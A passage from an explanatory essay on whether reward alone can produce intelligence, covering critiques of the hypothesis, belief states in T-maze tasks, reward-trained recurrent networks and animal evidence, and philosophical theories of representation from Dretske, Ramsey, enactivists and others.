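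Glukhov's other main objection is that the hypothesis repeats radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues deny this, arguing that reinforcement learning allows an agent to construct and use internal state. Glukhov replies that even Skinner allowed for inner states. He also matches behaviourist terms with those of reinforcement learning, pairing stimuli with states, responses with actions, and operant conditioning (Skinner's name for learning from the consequences of behaviour) with policy improvement.

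Glukhov is right that allowing internal state is not enough to separate the two views. But his matching of terms fits reward in the sense of strengthening behaviour, and it leaves out the predictions, models and plans that the hypothesis permits. Skinner wanted to explain behaviour without them, whereas Silver and colleagues explain the squirrel's return to the tree by its memory, and then explain the memory by reward. Glukhov holds that an intelligent agent needs a representation of reality in which it can compare possible futures, as a driver does when choosing between two highways to San Francisco, but he gives little reason to think that reward could never produce one.

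### Where the reward comes from

In the maze, a sensor sends the reward, but a squirrel's own body has to register that a nut was food and turn this into a signal its brain can learn from. Silver and colleagues fit animals into the standard scheme by counting the body as part of the environment, so that the "agent" is only the part that makes decisions. The squirrel's hunger then comes from outside the agent, although it arises inside the squirrel. This definition is consistent, but it means that "reward alone" already includes a good deal of inherited machinery.

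Evolution built that machinery, so two kinds of reward operate at once in animals. Silver and colleagues suggest that selection for reproductive success may explain how a baby's brain is set up, and learning from an inner reward may explain how it develops into an adult's. The inner reward need not be reproductive success. A squirrel can learn from the taste of nuts without any signal of how many descendants it will have.

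Glukhov rejects this picture of evolution. He argues that most genetic variation has little effect on fitness, and that evolution has no goal and no tendency towards complexity. Plants are the most successful organisms by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Most of this is compatible with outer selection, which requires only that designs which leave more offspring become more common, not that evolution maximises anything. But the success of plants is a problem for the idea that almost any reward will require intelligence in a rich world. An oak and a squirrel live in the same wood, and selection favours whatever helps either of them to reproduce, yet only the squirrel has a brain. Silver and colleagues could reply that an oak's body gives it a different environment. That seems fair, but it means that the need for intelligence depends heavily on having a body that can run and climb.

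When people supply the reward, it can reflect their own categories. The kitchen robot's reward might come from a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. If the robot learns to treat a scratched glass as clean and a greasy one as dirty, that may be because the inspector already makes this distinction. Reward could still be the robot's only training signal, but it would depend on the inspector's interpretation. Training on reward from a sensor that detects food in a tray would better test whether reward can produce interpretation by itself.

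Silver and Sutton want less reliance on rewards based on an expert's judgment of an action before its consequences are known. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. Someone still has to choose the measurements, so they propose a second neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning. However, the reward network would do much of the interpretation of the user's request before the agent learned anything from the reward.

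### Silver and Sutton since 2025

In a later text, from 2025, Silver and Sutton also treat reward as the agent's goal and not as the only thing it learns from. They write that a single grounded reward "may be sufficient" for broadly capable intelligence, and they also recommend a world model that predicts how the agent's actions will affect its surroundings.

Sutton was blunter in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*, where he said, "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." He described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a component that works out the agent's present situation, and a model of what its actions will lead to. He said the model is "not learned from reward". The agent learns it by acting and seeing what happens, and reward is a small but crucial part of what the model covers.

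He also told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary" and that it should include a component for the agent's growing understanding of its environment. This component resembles the drive to explore, for which Chomsky thought learning theorists had no independent evidence. An engineer can test the idea by adding the extra reward to some agents and comparing them with agents that lack it.

By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In their interview with Sequoia, Sutton said that built-in knowledge and learning need not be opposed in principle, although people who liked one had tended to dismiss the other. He also claimed that the field has no examples of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that someone could probably find an odd exception. Javed made the narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions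 it has discovered for itself.

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, where he wants to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, summarise the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." That would remove human text as a source of the agent's knowledge, but the agent could still learn by predicting the results of its actions.

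Huang and Lin add that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". The co-authors Sutton and Javed may disagree on this point. Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world, while Javed said that agents should learn from simulators they build themselves.

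## Internal state: what an agent keeps of its past

An agent that learns from reward has to keep some information about its past whenever the right action depends on something it can no longer see. The artificial rat had this problem at the two junctions that looked alike. A T-shaped maze is a simpler case of the same problem, in which we can work out exactly how much the agent has to keep.

### A maze that needs memory

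A rat starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where a light comes on to its left or right. Food is on the same side at the far end. The light goes off, and the rat walks up a corridor to the junction, where it has to turn left or right. The junction always looks the same, and over many trials the food is on the left as often as on the right.

Suppose the rat has no memory, so its turn depends only on what its camera shows at that moment. It then turns left with the same probability p whichever light came on. When the food is on the left it succeeds with probability p, and when the food is on the right with probability 1 − p, so its overall rate of success is

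½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

Training can change p, but this makes no difference because p cancels out. A single bit of memory solves the problem, since a rat that remembers "left" or "right" while going up the corridor and turns accordingly finds the food every time.

An *internal state* is whatever the agent carries from one moment to the next that affects what it does. In a wide corridor, the rat could manage without one by walking along the left wall after a left light and the right wall after a right light, then turning towards the wall it was touching. Its position would serve as its memory. If the corridor is only as wide as the rat, the rat can turn correctly only if something inside it differs between left-light and right-light trials. Rats with this internal state then collect twice as much food as rats without it.

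Not everything in the past is worth keeping. In *Uncovering the 'state'*, Langdon, Song and Niv (2019) review what animals and artificial agents treat as their current situation. They use a definition under which two histories put an agent in the same state if it would respond to all later events with the same actions. In their example, an animal earns a reward by pressing a lever after a green light, or by leaving the lever alone after a red light. The lever appears only after the light has gone. The animal should treat "lever after green" and "lever after red" as different states, but treat all the green trials alike, wherever it is standing.

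An agent that remembers a light but not its colour will treat the task as more random than it is. An agent that remembers the colour but also distinguishes trials by room temperature and the weather outside may learn accurately, but it will do so much more slowly because it rarely meets the same state twice.

### When the cues are unreliable

Now suppose the rat sees several lights on its way to the junction, and each is on the correct side with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Before the first light, the probability that the food is on the left is 0.5. After one left light, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

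(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

A second left light raises this to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

If the second light is on the right instead, the two lights cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5. These probabilities are the rat's *belief states*, the probabilities an agent should assign to the hidden facts given everything it has observed. The term is mathematical, so an agent can have a belief state whether or not it believes anything.

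Each left light multiplies the odds that the food is on the left by 4, and each right light divides them by 4, so the order of the lights makes no difference. Ten lights can come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, but these lead to only 11 belief states, one for each number of left lights from 0 to 10. The 252 sequences with five lights on each side all leave the probability at 0.5.

The rat can also update its belief state from the previous one and the latest light, then forget the light without losing any food. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) explains that the belief state is a *sufficient statistic*, which means that the best return an agent can expect depends on its history only through that state.

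Often, when the rat reaches the junction, it only needs to know which side has had more lights. But suppose a third tray at the junction always gives a reward of 0.9, while the food in the arm is worth 1. The rat should then take the third tray after five lights on each side, but choose the left arm after six left lights and four right ones, when its chance of success is 0.94. It now has to keep some record of how strong the evidence is. A running count of left lights minus right lights would work as well as a stored probability, so the reward doesn't determine the form of the record.

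### Networks that learned only to predict reward

Training may not find an internal state even if that state would be useful. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, looked for a useful state in recurrent networks, in which the activity at each step feeds into the next. They took their tasks from experiments in which a mouse smells an odour and gets a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The drop always comes in Task 1, but in Task 2 it is left out on one trial in ten, and the mouse gets no signal that it isn't coming.

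The hidden fact in Task 2 is whether a drop is on its way. When the odour arrives, the probability that no drop will come is 0.1. If none has come by the time half of the drops would have arrived, this probability has risen to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45) ≈ 0.18, and after 2.8 seconds without a drop it is 1.

The networks received only odours and rewards, and produced a single number, their estimate of future reward. Temporal-difference errors drove every change to their weights, so reward was their only training signal. Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks of 50 units on each task and compared them with a model that calculated belief states explicitly. Each belief state consisted of 25 probabilities, one for each point the mouse might have reached in its wait for a reward or the next odour.

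After training, the networks' prediction errors nearly matched the model's. In the manuscript version of the paper, Hennig and colleagues report that a probe, which took a weighted sum of the units' activity, accounted for 61% of the variation in belief states in Task 1 and 67% in Task 2, up from 38% and 41% before training. This improvement isn't a trivial result of the training, since outputting one number doesn't obviously require information about 25 numbers.

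They also examined how long each event affected a network's activity. In both tasks, a reward may come as late as 14 time steps after an odour, but the next odour may come as early as 10 steps after a reward. An agent that tracks belief states should therefore take longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. This was true of all the trained networks and none of the untrained ones. The networks trained on Task 1, where a reward followed every odour, also took longer to settle after an unrewarded odour than any network trained on Task 2.

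The probe is weak evidence by itself, because a recurrent network with random weights still holds traces of its recent inputs, and a probe can recover a good deal from them. Hennig and colleagues started with carefully chosen random weights, left the recurrent ones untrained, and trained only the final weights that produce the value estimate. The estimates were nearly as good as those of the fully trained networks. A probe could also decode belief states from these networks, but their activity took about 200 steps to settle after an odour, while the belief state takes 15.

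Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, although their activity resembled belief states much less than the activity of larger networks did. So the task did not require anything like a full belief state, and it is unclear why the larger networks acquired more information about the hidden situation than they needed.

Hennig and colleagues' networks also took no actions, since no action could have affected the odours or the rewards. Lambrechts and colleagues had already studied agents that did act, including some in a T-maze with a corridor 50 or 100 steps long. An agent received a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and lost 0.1 whenever it bumped into a wall. Only its first observation showed which way to turn at the end. Lambrechts and colleagues used reward to train recurrent networks to estimate each action's value, and measured how many bits of information about the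 belief state each network's activity contained.

This amount rose as the agents improved. In the shorter maze it could not exceed 6.67 bits, and the best agents reached about 6.5. The agent's position in the corridor, one of 51, accounts for 5.67 bits of that maximum, and the side of the treasure accounts for the remaining one. An agent whose internal state recorded its position perfectly but not the cue could not exceed 5.67 bits, so the best agents must have kept most of the cue as well.

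Lambrechts and colleagues ran a better test of what reward does by adding quantities that drifted at random and had no bearing on the reward. The agents received noisy observations of these quantities along with everything else. During training, the information in their networks about the maze increased, and the information about the irrelevant quantities decreased. With four irrelevant quantities, the networks still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was so much more of it to hold. But if the networks were keeping only random traces of recent inputs, what they kept would not depend on its relevance to reward.

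To make the treasure easier to find, the researchers had these agents move towards the far end half of the time when they explored, but nobody told them to remember the cue.

### Hidden states in animals

Real mice seem to keep similar information. Midbrain neurons that release dopamine respond to rewards much as a temporal-difference error would, becoming more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse. Langdon and colleagues point out that if an expected reward doesn't come, this activity drops at around the time the reward was due, although nothing outside the animal marks that moment. The animal must therefore keep some record of how long it has waited.

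In the odour tasks, dopamine neurons responded less to the drop the later it arrived in Task 1, but more the later it arrived in Task 2. The odour, the liquid and the delays were the same in both tasks, so the drop and the wait alone can't explain the difference. The difference makes sense if the mice were tracking whether a drop was on its way. In Task 1, a mouse can be nearly certain after a long wait that the drop is about to come. In Task 2, a long wait suggests that there won't be a drop, so a late one is more surprising.

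Hennig and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers inactivated the mice's prefrontal cortex. The dopamine responses in Task 2 then came to resemble those in Task 1, as if the mice no longer allowed for the possibility that no drop would come. Their sense of when a drop was due seemed unaffected. This is good evidence that something in the brain tracks the hidden situation, but weaker evidence that mice calculate belief states, because the two-unit networks produced the right prediction errors without doing so.

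When an animal has learned that a cue predicts an electric shock, experimenters usually try to remove its fear by repeatedly presenting the cue without the shock, but the fear often returns later. In the studies that Langdon and colleagues discuss, some animals still received occasional shocks after the cue, less and less often until the shocks stopped. These animals received more shocks in total but showed less fear afterwards than animals whose shocks stopped at once.

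This is hard to explain if each shock only strengthens the connection between cue and fear. Langdon and colleagues suggest that when the shocks stop suddenly, the animal treats the change as the start of a new, safe situation. It keeps what it learned about the dangerous one, and the fear comes back when it thinks it is in danger again. If the shocks taper off gradually, the animal has no reason to separate the two situations, so it unlearns the original fear. Nobody observed these situations directly, and another account of how animals group their experiences might fit as well, but it would still have to explain the grouping.

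### Skinner's argument that the inner state can be skipped

Skinner had a reply to evidence of this kind, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3* illustrates with thirst. Knowing that we can get an animal to drink by making it thirsty is no use, Skinner says, unless we also know how to make it thirsty. Once we know that withholding water does this, we can connect the lack of water directly with the drinking and leave out the thirst.

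The general argument, which Graham quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is about a causal chain with three links. Applied to the rat that keeps a running count of its lights, it runs:

1. The lights the rat has seen determine its count.
2. The count determines which way it turns.
3. Therefore, the lights determine which way it turns.

A psychologist who knows the law connecting lights to turns can predict every turn without mentioning a count. Facts about the count may help to explain that law, but Skinner insists that they "can in no way alter it".

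Skinner's logic is sound. If h is the history of lights, the count is s = f(h) and the turn is a = g(s), then a = g(f(h)), which gives the turn in terms of h alone. Skinner also had practical reasons for leaving out s. Anyone who wants the rat to turn left has to show it left lights. Elsewhere in *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3*, he says that inner explanations are not wrong in themselves, but that inner events are hard to observe, so people can easily invent them.

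However, g(f(h)) still contains f, the rule that sorts 1,024 histories into 11 groups. A psychologist who truly left out the middle link would have a list of 1,024 sequences with a response next to each. Even a correct list wouldn't explain why the rat behaves the same way after all 252 sequences with five lights on each side. The count explains this, because all of these sequences leave the rat in the same state.

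Skinner could keep the rule without the state by saying that the turn depends on how many more left lights than right lights there have been, a fact about the rat's past surroundings that anyone can check. This works as long as we know that the rat follows that rule. But a second rat might have learned a separate response for each of the 1,024 sequences. If both rats have had the same training and have always made the same turns, we can't tell them apart by their behaviour so far. When we show them an eleventh light, the first rat adds it to its count, but the second has never learned a response to any sequence of eleven, so it may do almost anything.

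To predict what each rat will do after a new history, or when we first add the safe tray, we therefore need to know what it keeps of its old history. Skinner could test both rats with eleven lights and write down a different law for each, but he would then be inferring their internal states from the effects without calling them internal states. Staddon (2021), a later behaviourist, explicitly adds the organism's state to stimulus and response in *Theoretical behaviorism*, though he means a theoretical state rather than a physiological one.

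Skinner's argument holds "unless there is a weak spot" in the chain, where one link fails to determine the next. Inactivating the prefrontal cortex created such a weak spot, and the usual history no longer had its usual effect. In an artificial network, a researcher can overwrite the count and see whether the agent turns the other way. If it does, she has controlled the behaviour without changing the history, which she could do only because she knew about the middle link.

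Skinner's demand that an inner cause must itself be explained, which he repeats in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 6*, still applies. A reward-trained network presumably keeps the count because counting brought more food.

### Inner events as covert behaviour

Another behaviourist reply accepts the middle link and treats it as more behaviour. Begelman (2013), in *B. F. Skinner on Private Events*, quotes Skinner's remark that we may behave "covertly" before we behave overtly. For example, someone may count the lights under her breath. Each light leads her to mutter a number, each number is a stimulus for the next, and the last leads her to turn. On this view, counting is a response like any other, and the laws of conditioning apply to it even if she does it silently.

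Behaviourists have used this idea to limit what an inner event can explain. *On Privacy, Causes, and Contingencies* traces any role a private event plays in behaviour back to an earlier public event. *Mentalism, Behavior-Behavior Relations, and a Behavior-Analytic View of the Purposes of Science* (Hayes and Brownstein, 1986) holds that science aims mainly at prediction and control, and proposes restating some claims about the mind as claims about how one behaviour relates to another.

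This is plausible for counting under one's breath, which people learn by first counting aloud, but it fits the networks less well. Conditioning works on responses that an animal tries out, whereas the activity of the units in Hennig and colleagues' networks followed strictly from the weights and the inputs so far. The learning rule worked back through the earlier steps to calculate how each weight had contributed to the error. A behaviourist could stretch "conditioning" to cover this, but that would invite Chomsky's complaint about "stimulus" and "reinforcement".

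The idea of covert behaviour does include a fair warning that an inner event need not be about anything. Suppose a clockwork toy replaces the rat in the first T-maze, which has one reliable light. A left light closes a latch, and the closed latch tips the toy to the left at the junction. The toy finds the food every time, and its latch provides the one bit of memory that the task requires. We could say that the latch stands for the side where the food is, but we could also say that the light triggers a left turn and the latch merely delays it. A dent in a car door also lasts, depends on what hit the car, and may affect how the door closes, but nobody thinks it represents the lamp-post that caused it. Reward can favour agents that keep something of their past, but what they keep is a representation only if it also stands for something and can be wrong about it.

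## Representation: when an internal state stands for something

In the T-maze, the clockwork toy's latch and the rat's one bit of memory both guided their owners to the food, whether or not either stood for anything. Philosophers have proposed several conditions to separate real representations from latches and dents, and four of them matter for an agent that learns from reward.

### Four conditions

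Accounts of representation usually start with correlation. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk goes with strong growth in the tree's fifth year and, in a dry region, with a lot of rain that year. The American philosopher Fred Dretske called this relation *indication*. Nearly everything indicates something, so indication alone is far too weak to explain representation. It also doesn't allow for error. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains that a state indicates a fact only if the state would not have occurred without the fact. If fertiliser widened the ring in a dry year, the ring doesn't indicate rain at all, so it can't indicate rain falsely.

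The system must also use the state because of what it correlates with. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, imagines covering a hole in his wall with a picture of a black horse. A picture of a white cow would hide the hole equally well, so what the picture represents makes no difference to the job it does there. By contrast, a driver stops for petrol when the fuel gauge is low only because its reading falls with the fuel level.

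A representation can also be wrong. In another of Dretske's examples, someone mistakes a bush beside the path for a crouching animal and runs away. The runner's inner state is a representation *of* a bush, but it represents the bush *as* an animal, and this mismatch is the mistake. The dent a lamp-post leaves in a car door can't be mistaken about the lamp-post, whatever shape the dent takes.

Finally, a representation can guide action when the thing it stands for is absent, as a map does when someone at home plans a walk. This is good evidence of representation, because an absent thing can't steer behaviour directly. But not every representation has to do this, since seeing a lion in front of you is surely a way of representing it.

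A household thermostat meets the first three conditions with help from its engineer. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. The bend correlates with room temperature, which is why the engineer connected the strip to the furnace. If somebody holds a candle under the strip, the furnace shuts off in a freezing room. We can call this a mistake, but only because the engineer wanted the strip to track room temperature. If she had sold the same device as a candle detector, it would have been working correctly.

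Each entry in a table of action values, which stores one number for each action in each situation, arguably meets all four conditions, although it stands for future reward and not anything the rat can see. The artificial rat's row for "light on" might contain 0.9 for pressing and 0.3 for waiting. The designer supplied the row, so the table isn't evidence that the agent discovered anything about lights. But after enough trials, the 0.9 matches the return that pressing tends to bring, the agent uses it to choose, and it concerns food that hasn't arrived yet. It can also be wrong. In Sutton and Barto's maze, the model-free rat's value for the left turn stayed high after the reward in that box had dropped from 4 to 1.

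Suppose the rat now has a network that receives camera pixels, and that after training, one unit in a middle layer is active in lit scenes and makes pressing more likely. (Real networks often spread such information over many units, but one is easier to follow.) The unit came to affect pressing because pressing while it was active brought food. Nobody designed it to detect lights or connected it to the lever. If sunlight glints off the steel tray, the unit becomes active and the rat presses but gets no food. If the network is recurrent, the unit may also stay active after the light goes off. The unit seems to meet the conditions without relying on an engineer's purposes, provided that the response to the glint is really an error and doesn't just look like one to us.

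### How reward could turn a signal into a representation

On Dretske's best-known theory, from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the glint would be a real error. The theory starts from a puzzle about how reasons can explain actions. A man walks to the kitchen because he believes there is a beer in the fridge. But nerve impulses make his legs move, and a complete biological account of those impulses seems to leave nothing for the belief to explain.

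Dretske's solution depends on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate with a garage door that opens whenever the day gets warm. The *triggering* cause is the rising temperature, which bends a strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. The *structuring* cause is whatever led someone to connect the thermostat to the door, perhaps a wish to let the dog out in warm weather. Biology explains what triggers an animal's movement, and Dretske thought that what a state indicates could help explain how the animal came to have its present wiring.

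His main example is the rat with the light and the lever:

1. Before training, some internal state of the rat, C, occurs when the light is on. C indicates the light but has no effect on pressing.
2. The rat happens to press while the light is on and gets food. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
3. Over many trials, C becomes a cause of the pressing movement, M.
4. This happens because C indicates the light. If the food had not depended on the light, C would not have gained control of M.
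5. C thereby acquires the *function* of indicating the light, and a state with the function of indicating something represents it.

A small calculation shows what step 4 amounts to. Suppose the light is on in half of the trials and the untrained rat presses at random. Unit A is active whenever the light is on, while unit B is active in a random half of the trials. After each press, a simple learning rule changes the connection from each active unit to the lever by

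α × (reward − 0.5)

where α is the step size and 0.5 is the average reward for a press so far. When A is active the light is on, so each press earns 1 and strengthens A's connection by 0.5α. B is active for as many unrewarded presses as rewarded ones, so on average its gains and losses cancel out. If the experimenter now rewards a random half of all presses, whatever the light is doing, A's gains and losses cancel out as well, although A still indicates the light perfectly. Reward favours A over B only because A correlates with something that matters for food.

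Dretske's rat already has an indicator of the light, and reward only gives that indicator a function. Training a network usually also changes each unit's incoming connections, so a unit that at first responded to nothing in particular can become an indicator.

If Dretske is right, something shaped only through behaviour can acquire inner representational activity, so premise 3 of the argument about reward is false. On his account, the rat acquires a representation of the light through the same lever-pressing routine that behaviourists used to argue that psychology could do without representations. Even an agent that learns only by strengthening responses to fixed stimuli can have representations on this account, though such an agent had seemed to lack them more or less by definition. One may suspect that this makes representations too easy to acquire.

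Some evidence suggests that nervous systems work the way the theory requires. Lockery and Stich describe experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. Afterwards, the gill responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to an unpaired neighbouring one. The change took place at the connection between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. The shock came whatever the slug did, so the experiments didn't test how nervous systems learn from the consequences of actions, about which much less was known in 1989. Lockery and Stich argue that this difference doesn't matter to Dretske, since in both kinds of learning an indicator gains control of a movement because of what it indicates.

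### Whether such a state can be wrong

Lockery and Stich accept that the mechanism is realistic but doubt that it produces anything much like a human belief. They consider a rat that gets food for only some of its presses while the light is on. If C represents just the flashes that came with food, the rat is mistaken about all the others. This is implausible, because the rat can't tell the flashes apart and goes on pressing for all of them. But if C represents everything that activates it, it also represents the glint correctly and can never be wrong.

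A sensible position between these two is that C has the function of indicating lights, because lights help to explain why C came to control the lever. If there were no glints during training, they can't help to explain this, so a later glint can lead C into error. A critic may reply that C indicated "light or glint" all along. This is part of a wider problem of how to choose between features that fit the reward equally well. Stich points out that C also indicates that a switch is closed and that the experimenter is in the lab. The problem makes it hard to say exactly what C represents, but it is less clear that it stops C from representing anything.

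Another difficulty is that reward does not always favour good indicators. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, notes that Dretske's definition requires the probability of the indicated fact, given the indicator and normal background conditions, to be one. Suppose the effort of a press subtracts 0.1 from the artificial rat's reward and food adds 1. If the probability that the light is on is p, pressing gains p − 0.1 on average, so the rat should press whenever p is above 0.1. On foggy days, when p is 0.2, a unit that makes the rat press every time will earn the most reward, even though the light is off in four out of five cases when the unit is active. By Dretske's definition, this unit does not indicate that the light is on, so it can't acquire the function of indicating it.

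We could relax the definition and require only that the light be more likely when the unit is active. That seems better, but then a state can be very useful for getting reward and still be wrong most of the time. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks parts of the failure point to a better theory.

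The first of Ludwig's two further objections is that beliefs don't have fixed effects. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Behaviourists faced the same problem with the patient's belief about her dental appointment. If C acquires its content by coming to cause one movement, that content is irrelevant when C later causes another. Dretske could reply that learning gives C a role in combination with other states, but Ludwig doubts that any process of reinforcement could do this.

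Networks give some reason to think that reward alone could produce representations. Suppose the artificial rat also has a gauge of its own hunger and learns that when the light is on, it should press the lever if it is hungry and rest if it is full. A network trained on reward can learn to use the same light unit in both cases, because training adjusts each connection according to what the other units are doing. The unit is then no longer tied to a single movement, though this is still a long way from a belief about an insult.

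Ludwig's other objection is that C already causes pressing by the time it has the function of indicating the light, so its having that function can't explain how it came to cause pressing. The explanation is just that C used to correlate with the light. This seems correct, and it is a serious problem for Dretske's attempt to show that the content of a belief explains behaviour. It is less of a problem for his claim about where representations come from, because a state could get its content from a history of reward even if a scientist could also explain the wiring by past correlations, without mentioning content.

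### Ramsey's firing pin

William Ramsey thinks that states like C are not representations. Tonneau (2011) explains Ramsey's reasoning with a comparison in *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Suppose a biologist calls a structure in the body a pump, but explains that it only absorbs a chemical. The structure sounds more like a sponge, and calling it a pump would be false. Similarly, a scientist who calls a brain state a representation has to show that it functions as one.

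In Ramsey's view, C is only a *receptor*, a state that responds reliably to something and passes on the effect. A gun's firing pin also does this. It moves when someone pulls the trigger, it sets off the cartridge, and the designer included it for this reason, but it doesn't represent the trigger. Ramsey also imagines planting a tree for its shade. The length of the shadow depends on the sun's position, and he planted the tree because of this, but he uses the shadow to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is.

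The firing pin is a hard case for Dretske. If a dropped gun goes off, the pin has moved without a pull on the trigger. The gun has malfunctioned, but it would be odd to say that the pin was mistaken about the trigger. A light unit that responds to a glint might likewise have malfunctioned without representing anything falsely.

Ramsey is equally strict about "tacit" representation, the idea that a network represents a category if it responds differently to members of that category. By this standard, he says, a vase represents the fact that it will break if someone hits it hard enough. This seems a fair objection to crediting an agent with representations simply because it behaves well.

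Ramsey does accept internal models as representations. A model's parts must correspond to the parts of something else, and the system must use the model as a substitute for that thing while solving a problem. A rat with a map of a maze in its head could find a route on the map before taking a step. Such a map also makes better sense of error. If it shows a passage where the maze has a wall, the rat will go wrong predictably on every route through that passage, wherever it starts. One false feature of the map explains all these failures, whereas a faulty firing pin leads to only one kind of accident.

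The rat that counted unreliable lights on its way to the junction comes close to meeting this standard. Its running count is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that the food is on the left, because each light shifts the count by one and the odds by a fixed factor. The rat uses the count in place of lights it can no longer see, both to choose an arm and to decide whether to take the safe tray. A miscount would distort both decisions. This model is very small, but it isn't obvious why that should matter.

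Ramsey's demand does not support premise 3, because it does not rule out a model that an agent acquired through reward. It means that recruiting an indicator is not enough for representation, and that researchers have to examine how an agent uses its internal states. Tonneau adds that even Clark Hull, a behaviourist, suggested in 1930 that conditioning could give an organism "an intimate functional copy" of a sequence of events in the world. Tonneau thinks this copy meets Ramsey's standard, but Ramsey disagrees.

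Tonneau goes further and thinks Ramsey's own analysis casts doubt on all internal representations. He argues that a map represents a town because somebody uses it as a map, but no little person in the brain reads the brain's maps. The usual answer is that the rest of the system can use a map without understanding it, just as a navigation program uses stored roads to calculate a route. Even if this is "using" only in a stretched sense, as Tonneau may say, it still distinguishes the rat that plans on its map from a gun.

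### Grasping a leaf without representing it

Hutto and Myin, who are radical enactivists, deny that cognition always involves representation. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) quotes their example of chasing and grasping a swirling leaf, acts they say are directed at the leaf "yet without representing" it. They think nobody has satisfactorily explained how states with content could drive action, and they prefer to describe an organism as reactivating and re-enacting earlier responses.

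An enactivist can accept Dretske's claims that C correlates with the light and that reward connected C to the lever for that reason, but not his last step, that C is *about* the light and so can be true or false. The enactivist objects that this step doesn't help us predict when the rat will press the lever, which seems right for a simple reflex.

Rusanen and colleagues agree that a fly may need nothing more, because it has few choices and its movements involve little delay. But a person reaching for a leaf has to combine vision, touch and the sense of where her arm is, and to control her eyes, arm and posture together. They argue that reinforcement learning models explain how she could do this, and that these models contain representations.

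In the models they have in mind, a *forward model* predicts which states an action may lead to. The agent then picks the action a for which the following sum is greatest:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

This means multiplying the value of each possible next state s′ by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose catching the leaf has a value of 1 and missing it has a value of 0. If the agent would catch the leaf with probability 0.3 by grabbing now, and with probability 0.6 by stepping to the left first, it should step to the left. The agent chooses before either catch has happened, so these numbers can't be responses to a catch.

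Rusanen and colleagues think the enactivists have taken too narrow a view of representation. Since the 1950s, when researchers found cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark moving dots, many philosophers have treated these "fly detectors" as the standard case of representation. Values and forward models serve to detect opportunities for successful action, and no stimulus has to trigger them. They stand for possible outcomes of action, and their success depends on how much reward they lead to, not how closely they match the world.

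This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a representation must be a response to an object in the surroundings, but it is less effective against someone who asks why we should describe the sum above in terms of content at all. An enactivist could say that the forward model is just more machinery, and that scientists find it convenient to call its states predictions. The better answer is probably the one that the rat's map suggested. If the forward model underestimates the wind, the agent will misjudge grabs it has never tried before, all in the same direction, and this pattern is hard to explain without saying what the model gets wrong.

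Two things limit what the reply shows about reward alone. First, Rusanen and colleagues say that the forward model represents the algorithm's "synthetic environment", the formal set of states in which it works, rather than real hands and leaves. How closely those states correspond to the world depends on the application. Second, a model-free agent has no built-in forward model, so unless one develops during training, the agent's values are the only clear candidates for representations of this kind.

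It may also be unclear whether grasping a leaf counts as cognition. In the online discussion *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Gualtiero Piccinini says that playing chess clearly does and photosynthesis clearly doesn't, but he doubts that there is a sharp boundary between cognitive and noncognitive processes.

### What a value stands for

If values are representations, we can ask whether they are more like beliefs or desires. In *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, Julia Haas connects them with desire and applies the distinction between reward and expected value to everyday wants. For example, grinding coffee beans almost certainly isn't rewarding, but it has a high expected value because it leads to drinking coffee, which may be.

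Haas uses this distinction to improve on Timothy Schroeder's earlier theory that to desire something is to treat it as a reward. Schroeder meant his theory to cover only things people want for their own sake. Haas proposes that an organism desires something if it unconsciously assigns that thing either reward or expected value. Her theory can therefore cover both the wish for coffee and the wish to grind the beans.

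Tan argues in *Can machines have desires?* that some reinforcement learning programs already have desires in Schroeder's sense. On this view, treating something as a reward means producing a learning signal in response to it, and neither pleasure nor movement is essential. As evidence that wanting can occur without pleasure, Tan cites an experiment in which heroin users in hospital pressed a lever three thousand times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that they rated as worthless. But an ordinary temporal-difference learner produces its learning signal from an external number. To desire food, it must also represent food, and the signal alone doesn't show that it does.

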